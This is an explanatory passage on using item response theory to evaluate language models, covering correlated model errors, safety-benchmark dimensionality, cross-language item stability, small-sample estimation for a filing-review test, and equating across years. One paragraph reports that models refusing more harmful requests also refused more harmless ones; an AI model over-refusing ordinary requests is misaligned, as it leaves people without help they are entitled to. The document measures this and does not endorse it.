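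Related language models reduce the information further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike when the two models shared a company or base architecture, and also when both were accurate overall. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges.

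Such figures overstate the problem for IRT because unrelated language models also fail together on hard items, and an IRT model already accounts for difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), the correlations between language models shrank substantially once the analysis included item difficulty, and some became slightly negative. Only the remaining correlation reduces the effective number of respondents. If it were 0.2, ten language models would be worth about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 3.6 independent ones for estimating an item's difficulty.

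Testers can limit this by choosing respondents carefully. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, selected 114 language models so that no two had scores correlated at 0.8 or more. Creating several respondents from one language model doesn't work nearly as well. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), an earlier study of personality tests created a sample by adding random personas to the prompt. Such personas may differ in tone, but there is little reason to expect them to differ in how well they read a scan.

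### Whether one ability and fixed item properties fit

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one ability could summarize eight safety benchmarks, which cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. One ability fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation between language models, while three abilities explained 77%. Language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so one score could not measure success at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

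A test model with a single ability can be inadequate even for one kind of test. When the November 2026 framework was applied to MMLU subjects, the largest component accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology and was almost 13 times the size of the second. In abstract algebra, the largest component accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times the size of the second.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* looked for differences that a single ability score hides, using 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions. It extends the Rasch model by placing every language model and question on a map. The further a language model is from a question, the lower its chance of answering correctly. Questions close together on the map often had the same correct answer. In one task about following directions, the 145 questions whose answer was "No"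 formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer was "Yes" formed another.

This affected comparisons between language models. Two closely related models differed by four correct answers on 250 questions, but one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Two other models had totals 14 answers apart, and their ranks moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the analysis removed the estimated advantage from particular correct options. The grouping was stronger when the evaluators scored option letters instead of the text of the options, so the scoring method caused part of it.

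The loan verdict has the same weakness, even though reports have no option letters. Suppose system A correctly judges 95% of firms that are in breach and 60% of those that are not, while system B correctly judges 60% and 95%. If half the firms are in breach, both systems score 77.5%. If 80% are, A scores 88% and B scores 67%. The tester should report the two rates separately, because a single ability for "drawing conclusions" cannot represent both.

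An item's properties may also change when it is presented differently. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems in 11 languages and one of general knowledge questions in seven. They fitted the IRT models separately in each language. Between pairs of languages, item rankings correlated at about 0.5 on average for difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. Noise probably doesn't explain the low figure, since estimates from two halves of the language models agreed well within each language.

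Dhar and colleagues then selected the most informative half of the items and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full benchmark, using language models left out of the fitting:

| IRT model used to select items | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only (Rasch) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.951 | 0.691 |

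The numbers are median rank correlations. A perfect 1.000 is surprising for subsets of about 33 questions, but the Rasch model did best on both benchmarks. More complex models usually fitted the data within each language better, but this didn't lead to a better selection. A bank that calibrates a test on English filings shouldn't assume that the difficulties will hold for French filings, or for running text instead of tables.

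### What ten language models can support

For a benchmark with 200 filings, ten systems and three steps, the full multicomponent model has 30 abilities and 600 difficulties. Fixing the three zero points leaves 627 free parameters. If each system does each filing once, each difficulty is estimated from at most ten scores.

Suppose the abilities are known exactly and all ten systems have a 73% chance of passing a step. The standard error of the step's difficulty is 1/√(10 × 0.73 × 0.27) = 0.71. The 95% interval is about ±1.4, which corresponds to pass rates from 40% to 92% for these systems. If their chance of passing is 88%, all ten will pass on 28% of the filings, and those filings will have no finite difficulty estimate.

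Twenty runs per system would reduce the standard error from 0.71 to 0.16, but only for these ten systems. If systems of equal ability typically differ by 0.8 in how hard they find a particular filing, using the estimate for other systems adds an error of 0.8/√10 = 0.25, regardless of the number of runs. Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that it differed between items, but they had far more than ten language models. Strong systems may also differ too little. When Anand included only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in judges' scores on three of four sets of items.

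Conditional correctness asks much less of the data, because it needs only three numbers per system. With the rates from the earlier example of 1,000 filings, a system might get these results on 200:

| Step | Runs that reached it without error | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Calculation | 160 | 152 | 95% | 90–97% |
| Conclusion | 152 | 137 | 90% | 84–94% |

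The Wilson intervals show that this system is clearly weaker at extraction than at calculation. But 200 filings are too few to establish small differences between systems. If a second system calculates correctly in 90% of 160 runs, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points and could be due to chance.

These rates still favor systems that reach the later steps mostly on easy filings. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns in its textbook on AI evaluation that when results are missing systematically, the method must account for why. The correct-input score avoids the problem but requires extra runs. If the tester can't do them, a statistical model can adjust for the difficulty of the filings each system reached.

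A hierarchical model can do this with ten systems because it first predicts each difficulty from features of the filing, as in the linear logistic test model, and then moves the prediction towards the observed results. Suppose the features predict a difficulty of 0.3, the ten scores alone give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.71, and difficulties typically differ from their predictions by 0.6. The observed results then get a weight of 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.71²) = 0.42, so the combined estimate is 0.3 + 0.42 × 1.2 = 0.8, with a standard error of 0.46. With four features per step, the model has 45 free parameters instead of 627, not counting the individual deviations from the predictions, which the model constrains.

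This works only if the features predict difficulty, and Paquin and Jain's barely did on MMLU. Ge and colleagues had more success with coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, their features raised the AUC for tasks left out of the fitting from 0.718 to 0.841. The fit to all the data reached 0.945. An LLM's ratings of each task gave 0.786 when the LLM saw only the problem statement and 0.845 when it also saw the code, the tests and the solution. A tester of reports should likewise describe the filing and the work it requires, such as the blur and the number of tables to combine. Even good features may not transfer to another benchmark. When a whole benchmark was left out of the fitting, the best set of features reached only 0.696 on it, compared with 0.571 without features.

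### When IRT is worth the trouble

There is a strong case against using item response theory (IRT) for step scores. A single ability estimate for extraction, calculation and conclusion would combine the steps again, as a single mark does, and strict scores on those steps also violate IRT's assumption of local independence. Within one step, if all systems do the same filings, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their percentage scores. A more complex model could rank them differently, but only by using item discriminations, which ten systems are too few to determine.

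One argument for IRT is that it finds faulty items, including those with mistakes in the answer key. Land and Bikel fitted each of about 19,000 benchmark items twice, once assuming that an extremely strong language model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would. If the second assumption fitted better, they flagged the item. Of the 200 items with the strongest flags, 190 had a wrong key. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest language models disagreed with the key, found 183 in its top 200. Other language models had helped to decide which keys were wrong, so both counts may be too high. A tester with ten systems can use the simpler method straight away, and check by hand every figure on which most of the strong systems disagree with the key.

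IRT can also identify informative items, which saves a lot of money on some benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full score on several safety benchmarks with only about ten questions, each chosen according to the previous answers. They could do this because they had already calibrated the questions on a large group of language models. In the Rasch model, the information from an item is P(1 − P), so a step with a 95% pass rate gives about a fifth as much as one with a 50% pass rate. A tester who wants to separate systems should therefore include more hard filings. The tester also needs a representative set, because the pass rate on hard filings doesn't estimate how often the system will be right on the bank's ordinary ones.

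The best reason to use IRT for step scores is to compare systems that worked on different filings. A benchmark may need new filings every year, for example because language models could have learned the old ones in training. Suppose last year's best system extracted the right figures from 82% of the old filings, and a new system does so from 75% of the new ones. The tester also reruns an older reference system, which scored 80% on the old filings and now scores 70% on the new ones. If the filings within each year are treated as equally difficult, the new ones are ln(80/20) − ln(70/30) = 0.54 logits harder on the Rasch scale. The new system would then have scored about 84% on the old filings, slightly better than last year's best.

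With 200 filings a year, rerunning only one reference system gives a standard error of about 0.23 on that shift of 0.54, so the tester should rerun several. The prompt, tools and marking must also stay the same, or a change in any of them will look like a change in difficulty. The tester should make this adjustment separately for each step, because this year's filings may be harder to read but no harder to calculate with.
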